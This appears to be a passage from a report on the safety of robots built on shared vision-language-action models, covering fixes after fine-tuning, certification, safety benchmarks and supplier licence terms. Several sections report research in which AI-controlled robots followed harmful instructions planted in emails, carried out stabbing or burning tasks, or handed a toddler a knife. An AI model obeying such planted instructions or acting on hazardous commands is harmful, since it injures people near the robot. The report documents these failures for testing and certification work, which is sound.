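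Adapters could help a fix reach these robots because they keep the maker's changes in a separate file, much as Android separates Google's system code from the hardware code. However, Android's two sides exchange fixed requests that Google defined, whereas an adapter depends on the internal workings of the base model it was trained with, so it may work less well once that model is changed. *ReLoRA* (2026) tested this by training a Llama model further on various kinds of data and then attaching its old adapters. How well they worked depended on what the extra training had changed.

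*Language Models are Homer Simpson!* (Bhardwaj, Do and Poria, 2024) describes a related method. It calculates a "safety vector", a set of weight changes meant to make a model safer, and adds it to language models that have become less safe through fine-tuning. The share of harmful answers fell from 18.6% to 5.1% for models fine-tuned with adapters or similar methods, and from 9.2% to 1.5% for fully fine-tuned ones. The models kept most of their skill at the tasks they had been fine-tuned for.

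Developers can obtain such a vector by making a model unsafe and then reversing the change. *LSSF* (2026) does this with harmful training, which takes only a small amount of toxic data. *EnchTable* (2025) warns that simply adding the vector has fundamental limits in stability and in how well it carries over to new cases, and proposes a more careful way of combining the weights.

All these results come from text or image models that don't control robots. *Bring Back Language to Actions* (2026) is the closest work on VLAs. It combines a VLA with the vision-language model it came from to restore language skills lost in robot training. None of these studies delivered a safety fix to a retrained VLA. For now, a robot maker could reasonably use the addition as a starting point for further fine-tuning, but sending the result straight to robots would be reckless.

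### Changing what surrounds the model

A maker can leave the VLA unchanged and add a guardrail or a better planner. This avoids most of the problems with weights, and one guardrail could in principle serve many differently retrained models. The maker still has to test the addition with its own VLA, because a planner designed for an arm that stops within a second may not work for a heavier arm that takes longer.

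A guardrail can act only on the information it receives. One that checks written instructions would probably approve "put the box down over there" even if "over there" is a lit burner. One that checks video could catch this, but it might also stop the robot whenever it misread steam or a shadow. The maker therefore has to retest the robot on ordinary tasks as well as hazardous ones.

Some researchers prefer to correct the weights because a guardrail has to intervene every time the problem occurs. *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) edits the VLA to correct recurring errors in a way that persists. The drawback for a supplier with many customers is that each manufacturer would have to apply and test the edit on its own copy of the model.

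Tighter controller limits work regardless of what the model has learned, and halving the speed halves the force of a collision. The maker or integrator can change the limits without any training data, so this is a good stopgap while the maker prepares a better fix. The drawback is that the robot works more slowly. If the heavier robot in the earlier calculation slows from 0.5 to 0.39 metres per second, its movements take 28% longer.

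Slower movement can also cause problems. The model learned from demonstrations at the old speed, so it may misjudge when to close the gripper. A humanoid that cannot step quickly enough may lose its balance.

### Stopping a robot safely

When no other protection is ready, the user can immediately keep people away from the robot, ban certain tasks or switch it off. A supplier can do this only if the robot depends on its servers, and cutting off the planner might leave the robot halfway through a task.

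Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *Teaching Vision-Language-Action Models to Stop Safely* that stopping a task halfway is harder for a model than refusing to start it. In simulation, they used several published methods to retrain a VLA not to perform a particular task. They then let the original model begin the task and handed control to the retrained one partway through. Some retrained models that never turned on a stove from the normal starting position did so every time when they took over partway.

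Other models left the task unfinished but dropped the bottle they were holding. A test that counts only completed tasks would record this as a success. Liu and colleagues therefore also counted physical incidents, such as drops:

| Model after taking over mid-task | Completed the forbidden task | Physical incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 99.7% | 12.1% |
| Retrained to avoid the task while keeping others (NPO-RT) | 31.9% | 19.9% |
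| Retrained to return to its starting position | 11.6% | 4.1% |
| Retrained to hold still (SAFI) | 1.3% | 0% |

Liu and colleagues based the third method, SAFI, on the refusal training that worked well in *HazardArena*, where the robot always began from the start of a task. SAFI teaches the model to keep the arm still and leave the gripper as it is at every stage of the forbidden task. The training also includes the tasks that the robot should still perform. Without them, the model stopped doing the forbidden task but also failed at everything else.

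Holding still is only sometimes safe. Liu and colleagues first checked that holding still would prevent harm in each task, and a robot holding a pan over a flame would fail that check. A maker can avoid a handover in the middle of a movement by installing its fix while the robot is idle. The robot may still face a half-finished task later, for instance after a power cut, so its maker should start some tests with an object already in the gripper.

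### How long robots stay exposed

Each maker has to adapt and test a fix separately, so some robots will get it much later than others. An invented example shows how much the slowest makers matter. Four makers have sold 10,000 robots based on the same model, and all the robots share a hazard. The exposure is the number of robots multiplied by the days until they receive a fix:

| Maker | Robots | Days until fixed | Robot-days of exposure | Share of total |
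|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4,000 | 30 | 120,000 | 7% |
| B | 3,000 | 120 | 360,000 | 20% |
| C | 2,000 | 300 | 600,000 | 33% |
| D | 1,000 | 730 | 730,000 | 40% |
| Total | 10,000 | | 1,810,000 | 100% |

Although 70% of the robots have the fix after four months, maker D, with a tenth of the robots, accounts for 40% of the exposure. Halving D's time to a year would reduce total exposure by 20%, while halving A's to 15 days would reduce it by 3%.

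D could do even better by switching off its robots after 30 days until the fix was ready, which would cut the total by 39%. But its customers would lose the use of their robots for almost two years, so D would have a strong reason to keep the robots running unless a legal deadline or the threat of a lawsuit forced it to act.

The number of injuries depends on how often the hazard hurts someone, as well as on exposure. At one injury per 500,000 robot-days, the example would lead to between three and four injuries, one or two of them from D's robots. This estimate assumes the hazard is equally likely on every robot, but fine-tuning may have made it worse on some and removed it from others. A robot behind a fence is also less dangerous than one in a kitchen. If D went out of business without fixing its robots, exposure would grow by 1,000 robot-days every day until their owners stopped using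 them.

### The risk of fast updates

Exposure would be much lower if a supplier could fix every robot at once, but a faulty update would spread just as fast, as it would with Google's direct updates to phones. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty configuration file to Windows computers that ran its protection software. Microsoft estimated that the file crashed 8.5 million computers, and airlines, hospitals and banks had to interrupt their services. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, but many computers kept crashing when they restarted, and someone had to repair them by hand.

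CrowdStrike's customers had a setting to delay new versions of the software itself, but it didn't cover this type of file. The company had checked the file with an automated tool, but a bug in the tool let the file through. Afterwards CrowdStrike said it would release such files in stages and give customers more control over when they received them.

In the robot example, staged release would add little exposure to the original hazard. If a supplier updated 100 robots on the first day, another 900 after two days and the remaining 9,000 after a week, total exposure would be 64,800 robot-days, less than 4% of the exposure under the four separate makers. If the update made robots stop working immediately, as CrowdStrike's did with computers, the supplier would find out after it had disabled 100 robots instead of 10,000.

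Rare faults are much harder to catch this way. The first two stages would give the supplier only 5,200 robot-days of experience with the update. If the update introduced a fault that injured someone once every 10,000 robot-days, the chance that nobody got hurt before the final stage would be about 60%. Once all 10,000 robots were updated, the fault would cause an average of one injury a day.

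## Certifying robots built on a shared model

A safety certificate is an inspector's written statement that a product met certain requirements. To judge a certificate, a buyer needs to know what the inspector examined, which requirements applied, who the inspector was, and which later changes would invalidate it. Later changes matter especially for a robot built on a shared model, because the robot's manufacturer may retrain the model or install the supplier's next version within months.

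A certificate can cover a component, a finished robot or an installation:

| Object | Example | What a certificate can show | Changes that call for a new assessment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Component | A computer that triggers emergency stops | How rarely the component fails when the robot maker uses it as instructed | New hardware or safety software |
| Finished robot | An arm with its controller and sensors | That its stops and its speed and force limits work | A new arm, controller or safety function |
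| Installation | The arm at a packing station, with its gripper and boxes | That the machine protects people nearby during this task | A new tool, task or floor layout |

A certificate for a component doesn't cover the whole robot, which may be badly designed even if its computer is certified. Nor does a certificate for the robot cover what an integrator later adds, such as a blade. A base model is at most a component, so even a perfect certificate for it would leave most of the robot unexamined.

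### What the robot standards require

The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which ISO revised in 2025. Part 1 covers the robot, and part 2 covers the installation, including the gripper, the workpiece and the surroundings. Home robots fall under ISO 13482.

ISO 10218 requires safety functions, such as protective stops and speed limits, and specifies how reliable they must be. A related standard, ISO 13849-1, grades this reliability in performance levels from a to e. An industrial robot's safety functions typically need level d, which means less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

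Neither part of ISO 10218 includes a test of whether a trained model makes good decisions, and the standard does not cover semantic safety. It addresses learned behaviour indirectly, by requiring limits that hold whatever the model outputs. A robot maker can therefore retrain a VLA without weakening a separate force limiter.

It would be very hard to show by testing alone that a trained model is reliable enough to serve as a safety function. If dangerous failures occur at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t hours is e^(−λt). At one failure per million hours, the limit for level d, this chance drops to 5% after about 3 million hours, so one robot would have to run for more than 340 years without a dangerous failure to show with 95% confidence that it meets the limit. Engineers can calculate the failure rate of an ordinary stop circuit from the known failure rates of its parts,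 but nobody can do this for the weights of a VLA.

Engineers can still use a trained model in a safety function if something else takes over when the model becomes unreliable. NVIDIA gives the example of an autonomous forklift that loads trailers. The forklift's safety sensors detect cargo and trailer walls as obstacles, so it keeps slowing down or stopping. In NVIDIA's design, AI software monitors the loading area through cameras on the building and mutes those sensors while the forklift is inside the trailer and nobody is nearby. A separate monitor checks for blocked cameras, failed lights and unfamiliar images, and if it detects any, the system turns the forklift's sensors back on. The certification company TÜV Rheinland inspected this concept. The design still depends on the AI software to detect workers, because the monitor would not respond if the software missed someone in a clear,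 ordinary image.

A humanoid robot that needs power to balance may fall when an emergency stop cuts the power. ISO has been working on ISO 25785-1, a standard for industrial robots of this kind, and NVIDIA said in June 2026 that it was an active contributor. Without such a standard, a certifier can assess a humanoid's stop circuit under existing rules but has no agreed way to judge whether the robot will fall on someone.

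The European Union's new Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027. Manufacturers can assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but an independent assessor, called a notified body, must examine safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform a safety function. If a manufacturer builds such a system into a machine, the notified body must assess only that system, not the whole machine.

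This rule probably leaves out many VLAs. If a separate force limiter protects people, the VLA has no safety function. A model that detects people and stops the robot has one, but its maker could argue that it is not self-evolving because its weights stay fixed after sale. A broader reading would include any safety function learned from data. Under the narrow reading, a robot with a retrained VLA could be sold in the EU without any outside body having examined the retraining.

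### What NVIDIA's inspection lab examines

In June 2026 NVIDIA extended Halos, its safety programme for self-driving cars, to robots (NVIDIA, 2026). The programme combines the IGX Thor robot computer with safety software and an inspection service, the Halos AI Systems Inspection Lab. The ANSI National Accreditation Board (ANAB), a US organisation that assesses inspectors and laboratories, accredited the lab under ISO/IEC 17020, the international standard for inspection bodies. The accreditation covers the lab's competence and impartiality and doesn't certify any robot.

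NVIDIA's *Ecosystem Safety for Physical AI* and its technical announcement describe the process roughly as follows:

1. A robot maker asks the lab to inspect how its product uses Halos hardware and software, and the lab provides detailed checklists.
2. NVIDIA's safety and regulatory experts review the designs and supporting documents in a series of audits. Each audit ends with a list of open points.
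3. The lab issues an inspection report and a certificate for the product and requirements it inspected.
4. The maker takes both documents to an outside certifier, such as TÜV Rheinland or UL Solutions, which decides on final certification.

NVIDIA has already had its own components assessed, which saves the maker time and lets it concentrate on its "own application logic". In a robot with a retrained VLA, however, that logic may be the part with the least evidence of safety.

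Agility, which makes the humanoid Digit for factories and warehouses, was the first robot maker to adopt Halos. It is building IGX Thor and NVIDIA's safety software into the system that detects people near Digit. The lab will check Digit's safety-related software, AI components and cybersecurity against IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, as well as ISO 13849 and ISO/IEC TR 5469. TR 5469 is a technical report that gives guidance on using AI in safety functions. It sets no requirements that Digit could pass or fail, although NVIDIA calls all three documents "rigorous standards". A stricter successor, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is in preparation.

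The lab's scope includes AI components, so it could examine a trained person detector. But NVIDIA doesn't list GR00T among the elements already assessed, describe any examination of a maker's fine-tuned weights, or explain which later changes would require a new inspection. A review of designs and documents can show, for example, that the stop signal has its own power supply, but finding out whether fine-tuning has made the robot more dangerous requires giving it hazardous tasks and watching what it does.

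### What the ASIMOV benchmarks measure

Google DeepMind's ASIMOV benchmarks are an obvious starting point for a test of behaviour. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, describe the second version, ASIMOV-2.0. They based its scenes of injury on reports from about 100 US hospital emergency departments. In one report, a three-year-old had put a pill from his grandmother's pill case in his mouth. People then labelled the correct answers, and the researchers tested the leading models of September 2025:

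| Task | Test cases | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the likely injury from a written description | 319 texts | 92.3% correct on average for the three best models |
| Judge how a proposed action would affect the risk | The same 319 texts | 74% correct for the top models |
| Find the last moment when a robot could prevent the injury | 287 generated videos | Average error of 0.75 seconds for Gemini 2.5 Pro |
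| Point only to objects that the robot may handle | 164 images with a rule | Models broke the rule in 38.6% to 75% of cases |

The models were much better at recognising danger in a text than at applying a robot's physical limits to an image. For example, a model might be told that an arm can lift only 10 kg and have to judge from a picture which objects are too heavy. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 most often broke rules about the shape and type of the gripper, which are among the first things to change when a manufacturer puts a model on a new body. Timing errors also matter, because an arm moving at half a metre per second travels about 37 cm in 0.75 seconds.

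Newer models do better on safety tests. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026) collects the figures Google published for its planners in July 2026. ER 2 followed safety instructions in 97.9% of cases, compared with 47.2% for ER 1.6, released that April. On a test of detecting people within a metre, the score rose from 51.1% to 93.0%. ER 1.6 scored lower on both tests than two general-purpose models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so a buyer could not have assumed that a planner made for robots was safer.

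Even 93.0% is far below what engineers expect of a safety function. If a person came near a robot ten times an hour and the model missed only one approach in a thousand, it would miss someone every 100 hours on average. If every miss were dangerous, dangerous failures would occur at least 10,000 times as often as performance level d allows.

ASIMOV-Agentic is closer to a planner's real job. According to Hansen and Xu, it tests refusals and requests for help, as well as whether a planner monitors its surroundings and can judge whether a task is physically possible. Google gave no ASIMOV-Agentic scores in its launch posts and referred readers to a separate safety report.

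### From a planner's score to a robot's conduct

A planner's results depend on what carries out its instructions. In figures Utomo collected, ER 2 succeeded in 74.0% of tests when a person operated the robot by remote control, 60.0% when a VLA controlled a real robot and 42.9% with a VLA in simulation. A person can interpret a vague instruction or recover from a bad grip. The tests measured task completion, not safety, but they show that a score for the planner alone doesn't reliably predict how well the whole robot will perform.

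Safety scores can drop in the same way. In *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots*, Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues (2026) tested five Claude models in six everyday situations, first in text and then with the models controlling a simulated robot. In text, the models nearly always behaved safely and honestly. In the simulator, they often misunderstood their surroundings, and Claude Haiku 5.5 brought a toddler a knife in 30 of 100 runs. The researchers designed the scenarios to provoke failures, so real robots would probably fail less often. Still, the result matches what Chang and colleagues found in planners, whose conduct also differed from their written answers.

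Models also carried out plainly dangerous tasks on real robots. In September 2026, robocurve published RoboHarm, a test in which three models controlling two-armed robots were told to perform five hazardous tasks. *AI robot arms were told to stab, burn and poison* (Popular AI, 2026) reports 22 explicit refusals in 300 trials, 20 of which came from one model refusing one task.

### What a behavioural test could contain

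Google's compatibility tests for Android checked that apps would run on an altered phone. A similar test for robots would check that an altered robot still avoids harm. It would have to run in a closed loop, where the model receives the result of each movement before generating the next.

*LEASH* (Huang, 2026) presents a benchmark, RoboRisk, that could serve as an outline for a certification test. It has 92 simulated tasks and 13 on physical robots, in five categories: refusing a dangerous task, repairing an unsafe plan, reacting to a hazard during the work, resisting planted instructions, and keeping track of safety over a sequence of events. Six leading models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, generally had high rates of harm. Huang then added a guardrail that reviews the task, each action and each irreversible step. This reduced harm for all six models and only slightly reduced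 their ability to complete tasks. A certifier should therefore test the model and its guardrails together and name both in the certificate.

Planted instructions need their own tests because the robot's owner may have done nothing wrong. *When the World Is the Test Suite* (2026) describes ArmedAgent, a benchmark in which AI agents control a robot arm and can encounter harmful instructions in material such as emails. Human judges rated 82% to 91% of these attacks on GPT-6 series models as successful, and the models never refused.

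The test should also score how the robot moves, since a robot can put a coffee pot on the burner as instructed but knock something over on the way. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checks recorded movements against limits taken from safety standards, hardware specifications, physical references or earlier benchmarks. It never bases a limit on the behaviour of the model under test, because a model that moves dangerously would then be held to a looser limit. A run counts as safe only if the robot meets every limit that applies to the task.

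*SafeVLA-Bench* also records how far the robot stayed within each limit or went beyond it. Suppose the force limit is 280 N and the robot's peak force rises from 240 N to 275 N after an update. Both versions pass, but the margin has shrunk from 40 N to 5 N, which gives the certifier a reason to look more closely. The benchmark needs extra sensor data to score distance to people, heat damage and spills, which would be among the most important measurements in a home.

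Such a test would take about 920 hours on a real robot if each trial took two minutes. Ruling out a 1% failure rate takes about 300 trials per task, so 92 tasks would need about 27,600 trials. A certifier would probably run most of them in simulation and use the real robot for hazards that simulators model badly, such as contact with soft objects.

### Certificates for a model that keeps changing

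The most practical objection to certifying a model is that the certificate covers only one version. Google released ER 1.6 in April 2026 and scheduled its shutdown for 31 August, so a robot certified with ER 1.6 would have lost its approved planner within five months. Utomo adds that Google's current robot models are all previews, with no stable name that a developer could keep using.

US regulators faced a similar problem with AI in medical devices, such as software that looks for tumours in scans. A manufacturer normally needs new clearance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) before it makes a significant change. Since a change in the law in December 2022, it can instead ask the FDA to authorise a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device. For AI devices, the FDA recommends that the plan contain three parts:

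- a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make
- a protocol for making and testing them, including the training data, the performance each new version must reach and how the update gets to users
- an assessment of the benefits and risks of the changes, and how the manufacturer will limit the risks

The manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the protocol. If an update fails the tests or goes beyond the plan, the manufacturer cannot use this route.

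A robot maker could use the same approach. Its plan might allow it to retrain the VLA on new kinds of boxes while keeping the same arm, gripper and speed limit. Each new version would have to pass the behavioural test and cause no more harm in it than the last one. The plan would not cover a heavier gripper or a move from GR00T N1.6 to N1.7. The EU's AI Act has a related rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after sale. Changes that the provider planned and had assessed in advance don't count as substantial modifications.

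The FDA's approach assumes one manufacturer controls the device. A robot maker can't write a reliable plan for changes to a planner that Google can replace on its own servers. An integrator's changes would need a plan too. The certifier approves only the procedure, so it has to either trust the maker to run the tests honestly or check some of the results itself.

Simulation could make it cheaper to test each version. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* (Gemini Robotics Team, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Google's video generator Veo to predict what a robot's cameras would show as the robot moved, and compared the predictions with more than 1,600 real trials of eight versions of a model. The simulator helped to predict which versions would do better and to find unsafe behaviour. A maker could use it to reject a bad update early, but an accurate ranking doesn't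 prove that the best version's failure rate is low enough.

### Training to a known test

Once robot makers know what a test contains, they can train their models to pass it, and this might take little training. Jindal and colleagues retrained the planner ER 1.5 on 200 pairs of images and rules made with the same method as ASIMOV-2.0. It then broke fewer rules than any of the other major models they tested, and its general accuracy at pointing to objects hardly changed.

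The planner may have learned to reason about physical limits, which would be a real improvement. Its training examples taught it to list every object and check each one against the rule, which is also a sensible method outside the test. But the test images came from the same recipe as the training examples, so the score doesn't measure how well the planner would handle hazards that the recipe never produces.

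Certifiers can make this kind of preparation less effective by keeping their test scenes secret and replacing them regularly. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test that does part of this. Each model practises ten tasks with a simulated humanoid, five times per task, and keeps only its notes and code. It then does the tasks in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. A safety test would also need hazards absent from practice, since a robot that has learned not to put a power bank on a hob may still put one in an oven. Hospital injury reports could supply new scenarios every year.

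### When the platform owner is the inspector

NVIDIA's lab uses the company's own staff to inspect how customers have integrated its products. If the lab is strict, it may delay the launch of a robot that would bring in sales of NVIDIA's computers. NVIDIA also influences the requirements, because as convenor it leads work on IEC 61508 and the coming TS 22440, two of the main documents for judging AI in safety functions.

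It makes sense to let NVIDIA do some of this work, because its engineers know best how someone might connect its safety hardware wrongly. Laurie Locascio, the head of ANSI, said in NVIDIA's announcement that the accreditation confirmed the lab's "competence and impartiality". However, ISO/IEC 17020 doesn't require every inspection body to be independent of the products it inspects. Its 2012 edition allows bodies that belong to a supplier, provided they have safeguards such as separating inspection from their other work. The accreditation alone therefore doesn't show a buyer that the lab is independent.

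The stronger safeguard is that an outside certifier makes the final decision. But six of these companies recognise the lab as part of their certification process, and NVIDIA counts certification bodies among the lab's members. If certifiers accept the lab's findings without checking them, one mistake about a Halos component could affect every robot that contains it. It would be better for NVIDIA to inspect the integration, and for the certifier to repeat a sample of NVIDIA's checks and test the retrained robot's behaviour itself. The current arrangement allows this, since a certifier can refuse final approval to a robot that has passed NVIDIA's inspection.

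## What the licences and model cards say about responsibility

What the model supplier and the robot maker owe each other depends mostly on the documents that come with the model. A licence or terms of use are a contract, which a company accepts by using the model. The warnings in a model card bind the company only if the contract makes them binding, though a court may treat them as evidence of what the supplier told its customers.

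Google, NVIDIA and Physical Intelligence all leave the robot's safety to the user. The user is usually the robot maker or integrator that obtains the model, not the person who works beside the robot. The suppliers' terms differ on which uses they forbid, whether the supplier can withdraw the model, and who pays if an injured person sues the supplier.

### Google's terms for ER 2

Google DeepMind tells people who want to test its robot models that it hasn't tried them on every make of robot, and that using them safely is "your responsibility". In its developer guide for *Gemini Robotics ER*, Google adds that developers must keep the robot's surroundings safe, because models make mistakes and robots can cause damage.

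Google DeepMind's model card, *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), is stricter. It requires "discretion" before anyone uses the model in production, commercial or public settings, and bars safety-critical uses. These include healthcare, transport and any other area where safety protocols are vital and a malfunction could foreseeably cause death, injury or property damage.

It is hard to tell which uses the ban still allows. A factory arm beside workers seems to fall under it, because a malfunction could injure someone, which is why factories follow safety standards. Yet Mercedes-Benz has tested a humanoid with Google's planner. Mercedes may have a separate agreement with Google, but a small robot maker has only the published terms to rely on.

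Under those terms, Google (2021) also forbids using its programming interfaces for any activity where their use or failure could lead to death, injury or environmental damage. The examples are nuclear facilities, air traffic control and life support, which suggests Google had greater dangers in mind than a robot arm, but the wording isn't limited to them. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* (2024) barred services marked "Preview" from production use. Google may have changed that rule since May 2024, but if it still applies, it covers ER 2, which is a preview.

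A maker that ignores these bans also takes on a financial risk. Business users must indemnify Google (cover its losses and legal costs) when a claim arises from their misuse, their breach of the terms or the data they sent. Google can also suspend a suspected violator without notice and withdraw the service from anyone at any time, for any reason.

### NVIDIA's two licences

NVIDIA puts its warnings in its model cards. In *Safety & Security*, the card for GR00T N1.6, the company describes the model as neither tested nor intended for "mission critical applications that require functional safety". Anyone who uses it in such applications does so at their own risk and "sole responsibility", and must first add the necessary guardrails. The card does not ban these uses, but NVIDIA's general technology terms forbid them unless the agreement for a particular product allows them.

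NVIDIA has published two licences with similar names for its open models. The Open Model License Agreement (NVIDIA, 2025) automatically ends a user's rights if the user disables, bypasses or "reduces the efficacy of" a guardrail in the model without a substantially similar replacement that suits the use. The Open Model Agreement (NVIDIA, 2026), released in April, has no such clause. Its licence is irrevocable and ends only if the user sues someone for patent or copyright infringement over the model or its output.

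The guardrail clause doesn't mention intent. Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals, so a manufacturer could in theory lose its licence over a side effect of training that it never noticed. NVIDIA probably wouldn't notice either, because it can't see models that companies retrain privately.

The clause may have little effect for GR00T, because it protects only guardrails "contained in the Model". A VLA may have no trained refusals to weaken, and NVIDIA tells users of N1.7 to implement guardrails themselves before deployment. A maker that added its own guardrail and later removed it to make the robot faster would probably not breach the clause.

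Another provision of the older licence could matter more for safety. It lets NVIDIA update the licence to comply with legal requirements, and users must then accept the new version or stop using the model. If a law required makers to install safety fixes, NVIDIA could add that duty to the licence of everyone already using the model. NVIDIA gave up this power in the April agreement. The older licence also incorporates NVIDIA's ethics terms, but these add little. NVIDIA's *Trustworthy AI* (2024) "encourages" users to take reasonable measures against harm and prohibits only unlawful uses.

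Robot makers have a good reason to prefer the April agreement. A company that has sold a thousand robots doesn't want its right to use the model to depend on whether NVIDIA considers a replacement guardrail "substantially similar".

### Which licence covers GR00T N1.7

NVIDIA has made conflicting statements about the licence for the N1.7 base weights. In the model card, a copy of which is on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, NVIDIA places them under the Open Model License Agreement, which contains the guardrail clause. On its developer blog, however, NVIDIA says the model is released under Apache 2.0, a widely used open-source licence. In *License not Apache 2.0 ?*, a user, hrayo712, asked NVIDIA to clarify.

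The October 2025 licence most likely governs the weights, and Apache 2.0 the code around them. The model card describes the weights, while the Apache notice, which appears in the instructions NVIDIA publishes with the code, is in the form used for source files. A related NVIDIA model, *GR00T-H-N1.7*, is also labelled with the older licence. So is a copy retrained by an outside developer, andrewc76's *GR00T-N1.7 Unitree-G1*, which passes the licence's terms on to anyone who downloads it.

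The April agreement does apply to at least one version of N1.7. NVIDIA (2026) fine-tuned the model to make a Unitree G1 humanoid pick up apples and released the result under that agreement in July. But a new licence for a modified copy doesn't change the licence for the original.

A maker's obligations depend on which licence applies. Both NVIDIA licences require users to indemnify NVIDIA against any third-party claim related to their use or distribution of the model. Apache 2.0 has no general indemnity duty and no guardrail clause. Until NVIDIA settles the question, a cautious maker would follow the October 2025 licence, the strictest of the three, and ask NVIDIA to confirm in writing which one applies.

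### Google's terms inside another company's model

Physical Intelligence publishes its π0 and π0.5 models in a collection called openpi. In the instructions, also titled *openpi*, the company calls the release an experiment. It developed π0 for its own robots and warns that the model "may or may not work for you".

openpi comes with both the Apache 2.0 licence and Google's terms for its Gemma models, according to *pi0-base PyTorch checkpoint*, an unofficial conversion of the π0 weights. The Gemma terms apply because Physical Intelligence built π0 on PaliGemma, a Google model, as Intel's *General-purpose robot foundation model (Pi0)* explains. A robot maker can therefore have obligations to Google even if it has never dealt with the company.

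Google's *Gemma Terms of Use* (2026) require a manufacturer that passes on the model to include Google's use restrictions in an enforceable contract with the recipient. If the manufacturer breaches the terms, Google can end its right to use the model and require it to delete every copy, including versions it has retrained. Google also reserves the right to restrict use "remotely or otherwise", though it has no obvious way to disable a model on an offline robot.

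### The terms side by side

The table combines each supplier's contract with its model card or instructions.

| | Google, ER 2 | NVIDIA, October 2025 licence | NVIDIA, April 2026 agreement | Physical Intelligence, openpi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must test the robot | User | User | User | User |
| Who must add guardrails | User, who must also keep the surroundings safe | User, who must also replace any it weakens | User, but the agreement has no rule on guardrails | No explicit duty |
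| Excluded uses | Safety-critical uses, and any where failure could injure someone | Unlawful uses | No list of excluded uses | Unlawful uses and those on Google's prohibited list |
| Can the supplier revoke? | Yes, at any time | Rights end if the user weakens a guardrail or brings certain lawsuits | Only if the user brings certain lawsuits | Google can after a breach of the Gemma terms |
| Who indemnifies whom | Business users indemnify Google for misuse, breaches and data they send | User indemnifies NVIDIA | User indemnifies NVIDIA | No general indemnity |
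| Promise of fixes | None | None | None | None |

Under all four sets of terms, the supplier provides the model "as is", without guaranteeing that it will work or suit any purpose. The terms also don't require the supplier to fix known faults. Google says that it "may" update Gemma, so it can but doesn't have to. When Google shut down ER 1.6, it told developers in its developer guide to upgrade by changing the model's name in their code. The instruction doesn't mention testing the robot again.

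NVIDIA offered only "best-effort" support during the early-access period of N1.7 and planned commercial support for the full release. By 28 July 2026 it listed the model as generally available, according to CodeForGeek's *NVIDIA Isaac GR00T N1.7 and Newton 1.4 Explained* (2026). A maker may therefore be able to buy support, but it doesn't come with the download. NVIDIA's enterprise software licence doesn't oblige it to provide support, maintenance or updates unless it has accepted a customer's order for them.

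### What the terms can do between companies

Contract terms can decide which company bears a loss. Suppose a robot that runs on an NVIDIA model injures a visitor, and a court orders NVIDIA to pay $2 million. Under the indemnity in either NVIDIA licence, the robot maker has to reimburse NVIDIA. This protects NVIDIA only to the extent that the maker can pay. If the maker has only $500,000, NVIDIA still bears the other $1.5 million.

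The maker can rarely pass its own losses back to the model's developer. If it has to recall its robots because of a fault in the base weights, it generally can't recover the cost from NVIDIA, except where the law bars a company from excluding its liability, as with gross negligence. Google limits its total liability for a claim to what the customer paid for the service in the previous six months, as far as the law permits. Under that limit, a maker that paid $3,000 a month could recover at most $18,000, even if the recall cost millions.

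The indemnity can also apply to people who earn nothing from the model. Under the wording of the October 2025 licence, a hobbyist who publishes a retrained copy might have to cover a claim against NVIDIA if a company installs that copy in a robot and the robot hurts someone. A court might well read the clause more narrowly.

A company can also take on more responsibility than NVIDIA does. The April agreement lets anyone who redistributes the model charge for a warranty or support, as long as they protect NVIDIA from the resulting claims. For example, a specialist could retest each new version on a particular robot arm and promise fixes to the companies that use it.

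Besides allocating losses, a supplier can set conditions of access, as Google did when it required Android manufacturers to provide updates. A manufacturer that breaches NVIDIA's older licence still has the weights, but NVIDIA has some control over new installations. For example, when the retrained copy by andrewc76 loads, it again downloads its vision-language backbone from a page where NVIDIA restricts access.

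### Why a disclaimer doesn't bind a bystander

A contract binds the parties that agreed to it. Someone who walks past a robot in a warehouse has never accepted NVIDIA's licence, so she hasn't given up any claim. Both of NVIDIA's open-model licences limit only what it owes "to You", the company using the model. Its general technology terms also deny liability to "any third party" for life-critical uses, but she hasn't agreed to those terms either. Whether she can claim from the supplier, the maker or the integrator depends on liability law.

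The bystander can't rely on the contract either. Google states that its terms give no rights to third parties. If a maker used ER 2 for a task that Google forbids and the robot hit her, she couldn't sue the maker for breaking its promise to Google and would need a legal claim of her own.

Google's developer guide requires developers who collect personal data with the robot to make sure identifiable people know about the collection and have agreed to it before coming near the robot. This consent doesn't cover the risk of injury.

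### The suppliers' case and its limits

Suppliers argue that they never see the finished robot. NVIDIA can't check how heavy a machine will be or where it will work if someone else will design it next year. The manufacturer's training can also account for most of what the robot does. On a simulated task in which a Unitree G1 carries an apple to a plate, andrewc76 puts the success rate of the N1.7 base model at about 0% without fine-tuning. The fine-tuned copy succeeded in seven of ten attempts. NVIDIA also gives the model's weights away, and it might stop if it were responsible for every robot built on them.

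Critics can reply that the suppliers advertise the models for the settings their warnings cover. NVIDIA called N1.7 "factory-floor ready" at release. It told developers in its forum announcement, *EARLY ACCESS*, that the new licence removed the licensing barrier to deployment. Hansen and Xu call ER 2 Google's "safest model", but the model card bars uses where a malfunction could foreseeably injure someone.

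For functional safety, the marketing and the warnings can both be right. A VLA can pack boxes in a factory as long as a fence or a separate force limiter protects people, and a supplier should warn manufacturers not to rely on the model for that protection. The two still conflict on semantic safety, because a force limiter won't stop a robot from handing medicine to a child.

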